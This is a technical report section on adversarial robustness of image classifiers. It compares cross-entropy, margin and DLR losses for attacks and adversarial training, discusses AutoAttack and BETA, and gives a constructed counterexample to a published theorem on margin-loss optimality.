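The attack succeeds less than half the time when the same difference is computed from probabilities, and every time when it is computed from logits. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives they tested, but in their table it never fails, though it changes the input about 25% more than the logit difference does.

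They explain that probabilities are almost flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary. For one function, they measured an average slope of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times steeper. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the size of the change stops influencing the search. Logits work better because the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example.

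Carlini and Wagner settled on the logit difference and added a confidence constant $\kappa \ge 0$:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{l \neq t}\, \mathcal{C}_l(x') - \mathcal{C}_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit, while with $\kappa = 5$ it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than the largest other logit. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks and larger values to make adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

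Apart from the floor at $-\kappa$, this is the margin loss with the target label in place of the correct one, and the attacker minimises it. An attacker who wants any wrong label instead maximises $\mathbf{L}_{\text{cw}}(\mathcal{C}(x'), y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. Most later attacks also fix the radius in advance instead of looking for the smallest change.

The attack succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, which ended distillation's reputation as a strong defence. This 100% success rate is weak evidence about present-day networks, because the tested networks had no adversarial training and the attacker did not have to stay within a fixed radius.

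### The sign of the largest margin

For a single input, the margin loss has a property that makes it the right thing to maximise. If a tie between the correct label and another counts as an error, then

$$\max_{\overline{x} \in \mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{L}_{\text{cw}}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x}), y) < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \widehat{\mathcal{C}}_\Theta(\overline{x}) = y \ \text{ for all } \overline{x} \in \mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon).$$

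Let $x^*$ be a point of the cube where the margin loss is largest. If the margin loss at $x^*$ is negative, it is negative throughout the cube, so the correct logit is the highest at every point and no adversarial example exists. If the margin loss at $x^*$ is zero or more, some wrong class has a logit at least as high as the correct one there, so $x^*$ is an adversarial example.

An attacker who could maximise the margin loss perfectly would therefore find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The share of inputs on which this attack failed would be exactly the adversarial accuracy. Only the sign of the maximum matters, so multiplying all the logits by ten would not change the result for any input.

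Gao and colleagues use this fact to prove their Lemma 4.2, which concerns a game whose payoff is −1 for a correct label and 0 for an error. The lemma shows that a best attack always exists, even though this payoff is discontinuous. The point $x^*$ is a best reply because either it produces an error or every point in the cube gives a payoff of −1. The follower in the Stackelberg game can therefore use the same attack for both payoffs.

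Robey and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 1. They count ties as correct, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the largest margin is above zero. The two versions differ only when the largest margin is exactly zero. A rule that breaks ties by class number would need extra care in that case, because it might label one tied point correctly and another incorrectly.

### What a perfect cross-entropy attack can miss

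Cross-entropy lacks this property. Section one's ten-class example from Robey and colleagues becomes more extreme as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes, the first of which is correct, and an offset of 0.001, the correct class has probability 0.011 at point A, one wrong class has 0.009 and the rest have 0.010 each. At point B, the correct class has 0.499, one wrong class has 0.501 and the rest have almost zero.

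| | Label | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | right | 4.51 | −0.095 |
| Point B | wrong | 0.70 | 0.004 |

If both points lie within the attack radius, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will not choose B, even though B is an adversarial example. Better optimisation would not help, because A has the higher loss.

To see where the two losses part, write the cross-entropy as

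$$\mathbf{L}_{\text{ce}}(z,y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{l \neq y} e^{z_l - z_y}\Big).$$

The sum runs over all the wrong classes, so the attacker can make it large by bringing many of their scores close to the correct class's score without any exceeding it. This problem does not arise with two classes, because there is only one wrong class. The cross-entropy then rises exactly when the margin loss does, so both losses have the same maximisers. With $m$ classes, a cross-entropy of $\ln m$ or more guarantees an error, because each term in the sum is below 1 when the predicted label is right. For 100 classes that threshold is 4.61, just above the loss at A.

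The 100-class example gives only two possible outputs, without a network that produces them. In an appendix, Robey and colleagues work through a complete case, a linear classifier with three classes and two input numbers. Its logits are $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in Euclidean distance.

| Loss the attacker maximises | Change to the input | Logits after the attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
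|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Margin loss | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The margin attack causes a misclassification, but the cross-entropy attack does not. At the starting point, the two wrong classes have equal logits, which increase in opposite directions along $x_1$. These effects cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, so the attacker uses the whole radius to lower the correct class's logit. To cause an error, it has to raise one wrong class's logit even though this lowers the other's.

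Under the maximum norm, both losses would lead to the same corner in this example, and the label would be wrong there. The two losses can still conflict under that norm in other examples. Suppose the input is a single number, and the logits change linearly from $(0, -0.2, -0.2)$ at the left end of its permitted interval to $(0, 0.1, -5)$ at the right end. The cross-entropy is highest at the left end, at 0.97, where the label is right. The label is wrong at the right end, where the cross-entropy is only 0.75.

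### When the gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy also has a slope of almost zero when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, and a computer may round that slope to exactly zero. An attack such as PGD then has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in published defences. Multiplying the logits by a large constant can cause it.

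Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD on the cross-entropy was ineffective against the original network, where nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

The margin loss has no such flat region at high confidence, since its slope is just the difference between the slopes of two logits. But Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt an attack on it too. They therefore divide it by another difference of logits. If $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits, their loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

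$$\mathbf{L}_{\text{dlr}}(z,y) = \frac{\max_{l \neq y} z_l - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

When the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −0.5 for both the logits $(2,1,0)$ and the logits $(20,10,0)$. Its denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so it has the same sign as the margin loss, and the margin loss's guarantee for a single input also holds for the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoPGD with each loss on 43 networks. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so most of the improvement came from switching to a margin and only a little from the rescaling. On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and at most 5 points better.

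### One search for each wrong class

The margin loss has a practical drawback of its own. Its slope depends only on whichever wrong class is currently in the lead. A search may therefore climb towards a class that never overtakes the correct one, although a different class would have done so. Robey and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of the two maximisations:

$$\max_{\overline{x}}\, \max_{l \neq y}\, \big(\mathcal{C}_l(\overline{x}) - \mathcal{C}_y(\overline{x})\big) \ =\ \max_{l \neq y}\, \max_{\overline{x}}\, \big(\mathcal{C}_l(\overline{x}) - \mathcal{C}_y(\overline{x})\big).$$

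Their attack, called BETA for "best targeted attack", follows the right-hand side. It keeps a separate perturbation for each wrong class, nine in total on CIFAR-10. At each step, it moves every perturbation in a direction that raises the logit of its wrong class relative to that of the correct one. It then pulls the result back into the cube and into the range of valid pixel values. After the last step, it returns the perturbation with the largest margin. In the three-class example, the search for the second class moves left and up, the search for the third moves right and up, and both end in an error.

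Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, at radius 8/255. BETA ran for 30 steps from a single start, while AutoAttack, by their account, ran four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy was higher under BETA than under AutoAttack on every network, but only by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, or 3 to 17 of the 10,000 test images. On the strongest network, accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was about five times faster on average.

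The comparison supports class-by-class margin searches in general more than BETA in particular. Robey and colleagues also ran the targeted version of AutoPGD, which searches class by class with a rescaled margin. With the same 30 steps and single start, targeted AutoPGD tied with BETA on one network and was slightly stronger on the other eight.

### The standard test and its limits

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Does simple trump complex?*, from 2025, describes it as the standard benchmark for robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) names it as RobustBench's standard tool. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, its four main attacks are:

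- AutoPGD on the cross-entropy, with no target label;
- AutoPGD on a targeted DLR loss;
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs the network's scores but no gradients.

In the standard version, each targeted attack tries nine wrong labels. That covers all of them on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999, so Croce and Hein use the nine with the highest scores on the original image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

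The mixture makes up for the weaknesses of the individual attacks. The table below shows the percentage of test images that four of the CIFAR-10 networks tested by Croce and Hein still classify correctly. The networks are by Mądry, Pang, Atzmon and Xiao, each with colleagues. The radius is 8/255 for the first two and 0.031, almost the same, for the others.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Square Attack | All four attacks |
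|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The choice of loss hardly matters on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On Pang's network, testing with cross-entropy alone would have shown almost 90% robustness, although the network has none. Attacks that use a margin loss can also miss adversarial examples. On Xiao's network, the random search found many that the targeted DLR attack missed.

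That last result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds for a perfect maximiser. The margin loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and a search that climbs from one starting point may stop at a peak below zero when there is a higher one elsewhere in the cube. Carlini and Wagner tried several random starting points for this reason. More starts and steps make the search less likely to miss a higher peak, but no finite number rules this out.

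Measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can fail on an image that is still vulnerable. The bound can be very loose. Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of them. Testers with limited computing power sometimes drop some of AutoAttack's attacks, as in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which leaves out FAB as too weak to matter for the networks it tests. Omitting an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

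Comparing attacks with one another does not remove the uncertainty either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, a framework that scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks together. If every attack misses the same adversarial example, no attack's score falls for missing it.

Finding a lower bound on a network's adversarial accuracy requires a proof that no adversarial example exists for certain images. Zhang and colleagues proved this at a radius of 0.3 for 93.32% of the MNIST test images, using a network they had designed. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same network, it still classified 93.96% of the images correctly. The true adversarial accuracy on that test set lies between these two figures, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images.

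## Does training on the margin loss give the highest adversarial accuracy?

For a single input, the sign of the largest margin loss within the attack radius settles whether an adversarial example exists. Theorem 4.4 of Gao and colleagues extends this from one input to the whole data distribution. Let $\Theta^*_{\text{cw}}$ be the network with the lowest adversarial margin loss, which is the classifier's best commitment when it leads. The theorem states that no network with the same structure has a higher adversarial accuracy:

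$$\mathrm{AA}(\Theta^*_{\text{cw}}) \ \ge\ \mathrm{AA}(\Theta) \quad \text{for all } \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{AA}(\Theta)$ is the adversarial accuracy of the network with parameters $\Theta$. This would be a striking result, since it would tell engineers which loss to train on and prove that nothing else could do better within the structure. But the proof has a gap in its last step, and a distribution with only two inputs shows that the conclusion is false as stated.

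### Where the proof breaks

The proof uses a second game, the one from the previous section whose payoff is −1 for a correct label and 0 for an error. By Lemma 4.1, the average payoff is $-\mathrm{AA}(\Theta)$ when the attacker plays its best response, because an input contributes −1 only if its label stays correct under every attack. A classifier that leads in this game is therefore maximising adversarial accuracy. Lemma 4.3 completes the proof by showing that $\Theta^*_{\text{cw}}$ is also the classifier's best commitment in this game.

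The lemma starts with the attacker. For any fixed network, a best attack under the margin loss is also a best attack under the count of errors, as the previous section showed. Gao and colleagues write this as an inclusion between the two sets of best replies, $\gamma_{\text{cw}}(\Theta) \subset \gamma_a(\Theta)$, and correctly infer that the error payoff takes the same set of values under either kind of best attack.

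By definition, the classifier $\Theta^*_{\text{cw}}$ has the lowest average margin loss under attack. The last line of the proof places it among the networks with the lowest average error payoff, and the only reason given is the equality between the two sets of values. That equality lets us compute every network's adversarial accuracy from its best margin attack, but it doesn't imply that the network with the lowest margin loss has the highest adversarial accuracy. Networks A and B from the first section show the difficulty, since B had the lower adversarial loss but A had the higher adversarial accuracy.

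An attack that maximizes the margin loss also maximizes the error payoff, because the attacker faces a separate problem at each input, and at a single input a higher margin loss never means a lower error payoff. But the classifier has one $\Theta$ for all inputs, so it has to trade off losses at different inputs.

### A counterexample with two inputs

The following counterexample was constructed for this report. Take a network with one input number, no hidden layer and two logits, $w_1x + b_1$ and $w_2x + b_2$, with all four parameters between −1 and 1. The label depends only on the difference between the logits,

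$$f(x) = Wx + B, \qquad W = w_1 - w_2, \quad B = b_1 - b_2,$$

where $W$ and $B$ can each take any value from −2 to 2. The label is 1 where $f$ is positive and 2 where it is negative.

With probability 0.6 the input is 0.75 and has label 1, and with probability 0.4 it is 0.25 and has label 2. The attack radius is 0.1, so the attacker can move the first input anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85 and the second anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. Any network that switches from label 2 to label 1 between 0.35 and 0.65 therefore has an adversarial accuracy of 100%.

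Suppose $W \ge 0$. The attacker then does most damage to the label 1 input at 0.65, where the margin loss is $-(0.65W + B)$. For the label 2 input the worst point is 0.35, with a margin loss of $0.35W + B$. The adversarial loss is

$$-0.6\,(0.65W + B) + 0.4\,(0.35W + B) = -0.25W - 0.2B.$$

For $W < 0$ the same calculation gives $-0.45W - 0.2B$, which is never below −0.4. The minimum is therefore at $W = B = 2$.

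| | $f(x)$ | Adversarial loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the lowest loss | $2x + 2$ | −0.9 | 60% |
| Network that switches at 0.5 | $2x - 1$ | −0.3 | 100% |

The network with the lowest loss gives every input label 1. Raising $B$ by 1 improves the margin at the label 1 input by 1 and worsens it at the label 2 input by the same amount. Since label 1 is more common, the average loss falls by 0.2, and it keeps falling long after the label 2 input is misclassified.

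If the box is enlarged so that the parameters range from $-E$ to $E$, the minimum is at $W = B = 2E$, and the network still assigns label 1 to every input. Gao and colleagues also claim the result for finite data sets, but a data set with three copies of the first input and two of the second is a counterexample. The theorem also fails when the classes are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.5 each, the loss becomes $-0.15W$ and no longer depends on $B$, so $2x + 2$ and $2x - 1$ are both minimisers, although the first has an adversarial accuracy of 50% and the second 100%.

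One failing structure is enough to refute a theorem about all structures, but it is natural to wonder whether hidden layers would change the outcome. With these data they do not. Take a fully connected ReLU network of any depth and width, and let $f(x)$ again be the first logit minus the second. The attacker can always use the points 0.65 and 0.35, so the adversarial loss is at least

$$-\big(0.6\,f(0.65) - 0.4\,f(0.35)\big).$$

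A hidden unit with output $u(x)$ affects the bracket through $0.6\,u(0.65) - 0.4\,u(0.35)$. For a first-layer unit $\text{ReLU}(ax+b)$ that is positive at both points, this expression equals $0.25a + 0.2b$, which reaches $0.45E$ when $a = b = E$. The expression is at most $0.18E$ for a unit that is zero at either point, and it is never below $-0.12E$ for any unit. Later layers preserve this ordering because each one multiplies the largest value by at least as much as the others.

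The bracket is therefore largest when every hidden weight and constant is $E$, and the last layer has $E$ for the first logit and $-E$ for the second. With these parameters, $f$ rises with $x$, so 0.65 and 0.35 are the worst points and the bound is exact. But $f$ is positive everywhere, so every input gets label 1. Another network with the same structure reaches 100% adversarial accuracy, because one unit per layer can pass $x$ forward and the last layer can switch labels at 0.5.

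The claim could still hold for a particular deep network on a particular data set. On CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest adversarial margin loss might also have the highest adversarial accuracy, but we would need a separate argument to know it. Gao and colleagues trained two networks on the margin loss but did not train the same networks on another loss for comparison, so their experiments do not show whether the claim holds.

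There seems to be no published correction. *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning*, a 2023 workshop abstract from the same group, repeats the claim that adversarial training with the margin loss gives "a network with optimal adversarial accuracy".

### Cutting the loss off at both ends

The margin loss fails because it keeps rewarding margins that are already large enough. It also penalises a bad error more than a slight one, which adversarial accuracy does not. Both effects disappear if we cut the loss off. Let $t_i(\Theta)$ be the largest margin loss that the attacker can cause at input $i$, and replace it with

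$$c_\tau(t) = \max\big(-\tau,\ \min(t, 0)\big), \qquad \tau > 0.$$

Every error now has a loss of 0, and no correct answer has a loss below $-\tau$. The clipped loss is continuous, so Theorem 3.5 still guarantees that a best network exists in the box. The attacker's problem stays the same, because any point that maximises the margin loss also maximises the clipped loss.

On a sample of $N$ inputs, let $k(\Theta)$ be the number that withstand every attack, and let $k^*$ be the highest such number for the structure. Suppose the box contains a network $\Theta^\circ$ that protects $k^*$ inputs with a margin of at least $\tau$ at each, so that $t_i(\Theta^\circ) \le -\tau$ there. Then any network $\Theta'$ with the lowest average clipped loss also protects $k^*$ inputs:

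1. Protected inputs contribute at least $-\tau$ each and the others contribute 0, so the average clipped loss of $\Theta'$ is at least $-\tau k(\Theta')/N$.
2. It is at most the average clipped loss of $\Theta^\circ$, because $\Theta'$ is a minimiser.
3. The average clipped loss of $\Theta^\circ$ is exactly $-\tau k^*/N$.
4. Hence $k(\Theta') \ge k^*$, and since $k^*$ is the highest possible number, the two are equal.

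A large enough box always contains such a network. If a network protects $k^*$ inputs, its smallest margin among them is a positive number $\mu$, because there are only finitely many, and multiplying the last layer by $\tau/\mu$ raises that margin to $\tau$ without changing a label. Alternatively, we can keep the box and choose a smaller $\tau$. Even a tiny box only limits how large the margins can be. It excludes no pattern of labels, because shrinking the parameters of a ReLU network by suitable amounts in each layer shrinks all its logits by the same factor.

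In the example with $E = 1$, the network $2x - 1$ has a margin of 0.3 at both inputs, so $\tau = 0.3$ meets the condition. Its clipped loss is −0.3, which is lower than the −0.18 of $2x + 2$. With $\tau = 1$ the condition fails. The conclusion fails too, because the loss of $2x - 1$ is still −0.3 but that of $2x + 2$ is now lower, at −0.6.

For a distribution, steps 1 and 2 give a slightly weaker result. If $\Theta'$ minimises the expected clipped loss and $t_\Theta$ is the largest margin loss at a random input, then

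$$\mathrm{AA}(\Theta') \ \ge\ \mathbb{P}(t_\Theta \le -\tau) \quad \text{for every } \Theta \text{ in the box.}$$

So the trained network protects at least as many inputs as any other network in the box protects with a margin of $\tau$. This guarantee also makes sense for the distribution from the previous section, where no network attains the supremum of adversarial accuracy and we can only hope to come close to it.

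The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 + t)$, is flat only for large margins. In the example it is zero when both inputs have a margin of at least 1. The two margins can add up to at most $0.3W$, or $0.6E$, so this becomes possible at $E = 10/3$. Every minimiser of the hinge loss already has an adversarial accuracy of 100% once $E$ exceeds $5/3$, although the loss stays above zero until $E = 10/3$. The table compares the losses on the two-input example with unequal classes, where the attacker maximises the same loss that the classifier minimises.

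| Loss minimised | Adversarial accuracy at $E = 1$ | Box needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 60% | none is large enough |
| Cross-entropy | 60% | $E$ above 1.16 |
| Hinge loss | 60% | $E$ above 1.67 |
| Clipped loss, $\tau = 1$ | 60% | $E$ above 1.67 |
| Clipped loss, $\tau = 0.3$ | 100% | $E$ above 0.5 |

The hinge loss and the cross-entropy do well here because one network can protect both inputs. They can fail when errors are unavoidable, since a single bad error can add more to the loss than two slight ones. If we chose between networks A and B from the first section by average hinge loss, we would pick B, with 0.75 to A's 1.43, and lose 25 points of adversarial accuracy. With the clipped loss at $\tau = 0.1$, we would pick A, since the loss is −0.075 for A and −0.05 for B.

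Clipping can make the minimiser harder to find, which is why engineers do not simply adopt it. Like the count of errors, the clipped loss has zero gradient at an input that the attacker can push clearly past the boundary, and early in training most inputs may be like this. The guarantee applies only if training finds the minimiser.

### When does a surrogate lead to the lowest error?

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name of consistency, mostly for two classes. Let $s$ be the score of the correct label, which for a two-class network is its logit minus the other one. A surrogate loss is then a function $\phi(s)$. The margin loss is $-s$, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-s)$ and the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. The clipped loss also has a place in this literature. If we add $\tau$ and divide by $\tau$, it becomes the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho = \tau$:

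$$\phi_\rho(s) = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1 - s/\rho)\big).$$

Frank calls a loss consistent for a data distribution if, whenever the surrogate loss of a sequence of scoring functions approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate also approaches its own lowest possible value. The loss is adversarially consistent if this holds when both quantities are measured under attack. The definition uses sequences because a minimiser may not exist. It allows any scoring function, so it does not account for the limits of a fixed model structure.

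Without an attacker, the hinge loss and the cross-entropy are consistent for every distribution, which has long been the justification for training on them. That justification is weaker under attack. The early results concerned calibration, a related property that is checked one input at a time. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated surrogate losses for adversarially robust classification*, found that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. Awasthi, Frank, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and consistency of adversarial surrogate losses*, extended the analysis to non-linear classifiers. They also showed that calibration does not imply consistency under attack, although the two are equivalent without an attacker if any function is allowed.

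Laurent Meunier and colleagues (2022), in *Towards consistency in adversarial classification*, gave a distribution for which convex losses fail. In Frank's version, two equally common classes are both spread evenly over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin. The input contains no information about the label, so no classifier has an error rate below 1/2, and one that always gives the same answer achieves 1/2. Now suppose the score for class $+1$ is $1/n$ everywhere except at the origin, where it is $-1/n$. Every input is within $\varepsilon$ of the origin, so the attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign, and the error rate is 100%.

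The surrogate loss of this strange classifier is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows. For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is the lowest value any classifier can reach on these data, because the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$ is at least $\phi(0)$. So the surrogate loss approaches its minimum while the error rate stays at twice the best possible value. The $\rho$-margin loss avoids this because it equals 1 for the strange classifiers, while a constant score of $\rho$ has an average loss of 1/2.

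That comparison is the general test. For a continuous loss that never rises with $s$ and tends to zero, Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved that it is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_s\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(s) + \phi(-s)\big) \ <\ \phi(0).$$

No convex loss passes, whereas the $\rho$-margin loss does, as does a sigmoid curve shifted to one side.

Convex losses fail to be adversarially consistent only for rather special data. When the data have a probability density, a loss such as the cross-entropy is adversarially consistent for those data if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". We describe each optimal classifier by the region it labels $+1$. Two optimal regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. This means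 that how we label the points on which the two classifiers disagree doesn't affect optimality. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

In the example with the ball, labelling everything $+1$ and labelling nothing $+1$ are both optimal. These two classifiers are not equivalent, because the classifier that labels everything except the origin $+1$ lies between them and has an error rate of 100%.

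The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves zero probability on inputs where the two labels are equally likely. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means 1 and −1, the optimal attack at radius 0.5 leaves the labels equally likely only at 0, a single point with zero probability. Adversarial training on a convex loss such as the cross-entropy is therefore consistent for these data, and the same holds at any radius below 1. Once the radius reaches 1, the attacker can make the two curves coincide, so the labels are equally likely at every attacked input and consistency fails.

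Consistency concerns only the limit. An engineer who stops short of the minimum would like to know how far the error rate can be from its optimum, and Frank's paper from 2025 derives bounds on this. Without an attacker, the classical bound for losses that pass the test above is

$$\text{excess error} \ \le\ \frac{\text{excess surrogate loss}}{\phi(0) - \inf_s \frac{1}{2}(\phi(s) + \phi(-s))},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. For the $\rho$-margin loss the denominator is 1/2, so the excess error is at most twice the excess loss. Frank proves that proportional bounds also hold under attack for adversarially consistent losses. They hold for other losses too, under mild conditions, if the optimal attack leaves one label ahead of the other by a fixed minimum at every input. Convex losses without that property still have a bound whenever they are consistent for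 the data, but its form depends on the distribution.

### Back to a fixed structure

The failure in the two-input counterexample comes from restricting the classifier to linear functions, so these theorems do not explain it. If the classifier could use any function with scores between −1 and 1, the lowest adversarial margin loss would come from a score of 1 near 0.75 and −1 near 0.25, and the adversarial accuracy would be 100%. A linear function can't make both margins large, so the one with the lowest loss misclassifies the less common class.

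Yutao Zhong's thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, studies bounds like Frank's, but with the best network in the class as the benchmark instead of the best function of any kind. Suppose the class contains the zero function, and there is some input that one network robustly labels $+1$ and another robustly labels $-1$. Then, for convex losses under attack, no bound of this form that holds for every distribution can guarantee an excess error below 1/2, even when the excess surrogate loss is zero. The same is true of symmetric losses, for which $\phi(s) + \phi(-s)$ is constant. The two-class margin loss is a straight line, so it is both convex and symmetric (with bounded scores, we can add a constant to keep it positive).

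For linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, the thesis derives useful bounds for the $\rho$-margin loss. These bounds contain a correction, called the minimizability gap, which measures how much lower the expected loss could be if we could pick a different network for each input. In the two-input example with $E = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, the lowest expected $\rho$-margin loss of any one network is 0.4. With a separate network for each input it would be 0, so the gap is 0.4, which equals the share of inputs on which the best network for this loss errs. A larger box or a smaller $\rho$ closes the gap, and either change also restored the conclusion in the finite-sample proof.

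So Gao and colleagues were right that a loss based on the margin can lead to the highest adversarial accuracy, but the loss has to be clipped and the box has to be large enough for the chosen $\tau$. The thesis extends the theory to several classes and to smooth variants of the cross-entropy designed for adversarial training. It reports that training with these losses gave higher clean and adversarial accuracy than TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training.

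### Different payoffs for the two players

Robey and colleagues draw a different lesson from the mismatch between losses and errors. In their view the two players should not share a payoff at all. The attacker wants errors, and the margin loss finds them. The classifier wants few errors, and the cross-entropy can remain its surrogate. This gives a game that is no longer zero-sum:

$$\min_\Theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{L}_{\text{ce}}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x + \delta^*), y)\big], \qquad \delta^* \in \operatorname{argmax}_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{L}_{\text{cw}}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x + \delta), y).$$

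The classifier still moves first, and the attacker responds. In the BETA-AT training method, the attacker runs the class-by-class search described in the previous section, and the network then takes a training step on the resulting image using the cross-entropy loss.

This arrangement is appealing because it ties the classifier's loss to real errors. A perfect margin attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so the classifier's average loss divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the share of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified.

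Ordinary adversarial training on the cross-entropy has the same kind of bound, as the first section showed, so Robey and colleagues overstate the difference when they present this as a guarantee that ordinary training lacks. The bound from the new game is lower or equal, because the margin attack need not maximize the cross-entropy. The more serious problem with ordinary training is that its attack can miss an adversarial example and so train the network on a harmless image.

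Minimising an upper bound on the error rate also does not guarantee the fewest errors, as the two-input example again shows. With two classes, the cross-entropy and the margin loss have the same maximisers, so the game of Robey and colleagues is the same as ordinary adversarial training on the cross-entropy. At $E = 1$, the classifier's best choice is $f(x) \approx 2x - 0.65$, with a loss of 0.539. It labels both unaltered inputs correctly. But its score at 0.35 is still slightly positive, so the attacker can always make it misclassify the label 2 input, and the adversarial accuracy is 60%. The fully robust network $2x - 1$ has a higher loss, 0.554, so training does not select it. Dividing 0.539 by $\ln 2$ gives an upper bound of 78% on the error rate, which is correct but of little use because the actual rate is 40%.

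The formulation also doesn't specify how the attacker chooses among perturbations that tie for the largest margin loss. These may have different cross-entropies, and the classifier's loss then depends on which one the attacker picks. Brückner and Scheffer resolved such ties in their spam game by assuming the worst case for the leader.

### What the new game gained in practice

Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, some by ordinary adversarial training with PGD and some with BETA-AT. They were mainly interested in robust overfitting, which often occurs in ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy under attack on the test images peaks just after training first reduces its step size, here after 100 passes through the data, and then declines as training continues. They therefore tested two saved versions of each network, the one that did best on a separate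 validation set and the one from the end of training. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The number after each method's name is the number of attack steps used in training, and the PGD attack used for testing has 40 steps.

| Training | Clean, best | Clean, last | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoPGD, best | AutoPGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 83.21 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
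| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02 | 86.67 | 43.94 | 42.56 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 | 85.30 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 | 81.72 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Under PGD, ordinary training lost 6.5 points of accuracy between its best version and its last, while BETA-AT with ten steps lost 0.2. The last version of BETA-AT reached 45.00%, against 39.45% for ordinary training. The best versions were about equally robust under AutoPGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%, but BETA-AT had 1.7 points more clean accuracy. Using more attack steps in BETA-AT raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy.

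AutoPGD is supposed to be a stronger attack than plain PGD, yet the last version of the PGD-trained network scores 42.62% against AutoPGD and only 39.45% against plain PGD. The lower figure is more trustworthy, since any successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable. Robey and colleagues also tested with ten steps of BETA, under which the best version of the PGD-trained network scored 43.64%. If we take each network's lowest score under any attack in their table, BETA-AT with ten steps leads by 0.7 points for the best versions and by 4.7 for the last ones.

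An engineer can get most of BETA-AT's advantage at the end of training with less computation by training with PGD and saving the best version of the network during training. Each step of BETA-AT takes more computation because it updates nine perturbations per image, while PGD updates one. A fair comparison would give PGD the same amount of computation, for example through more steps or several starting points, but the table doesn't include one.

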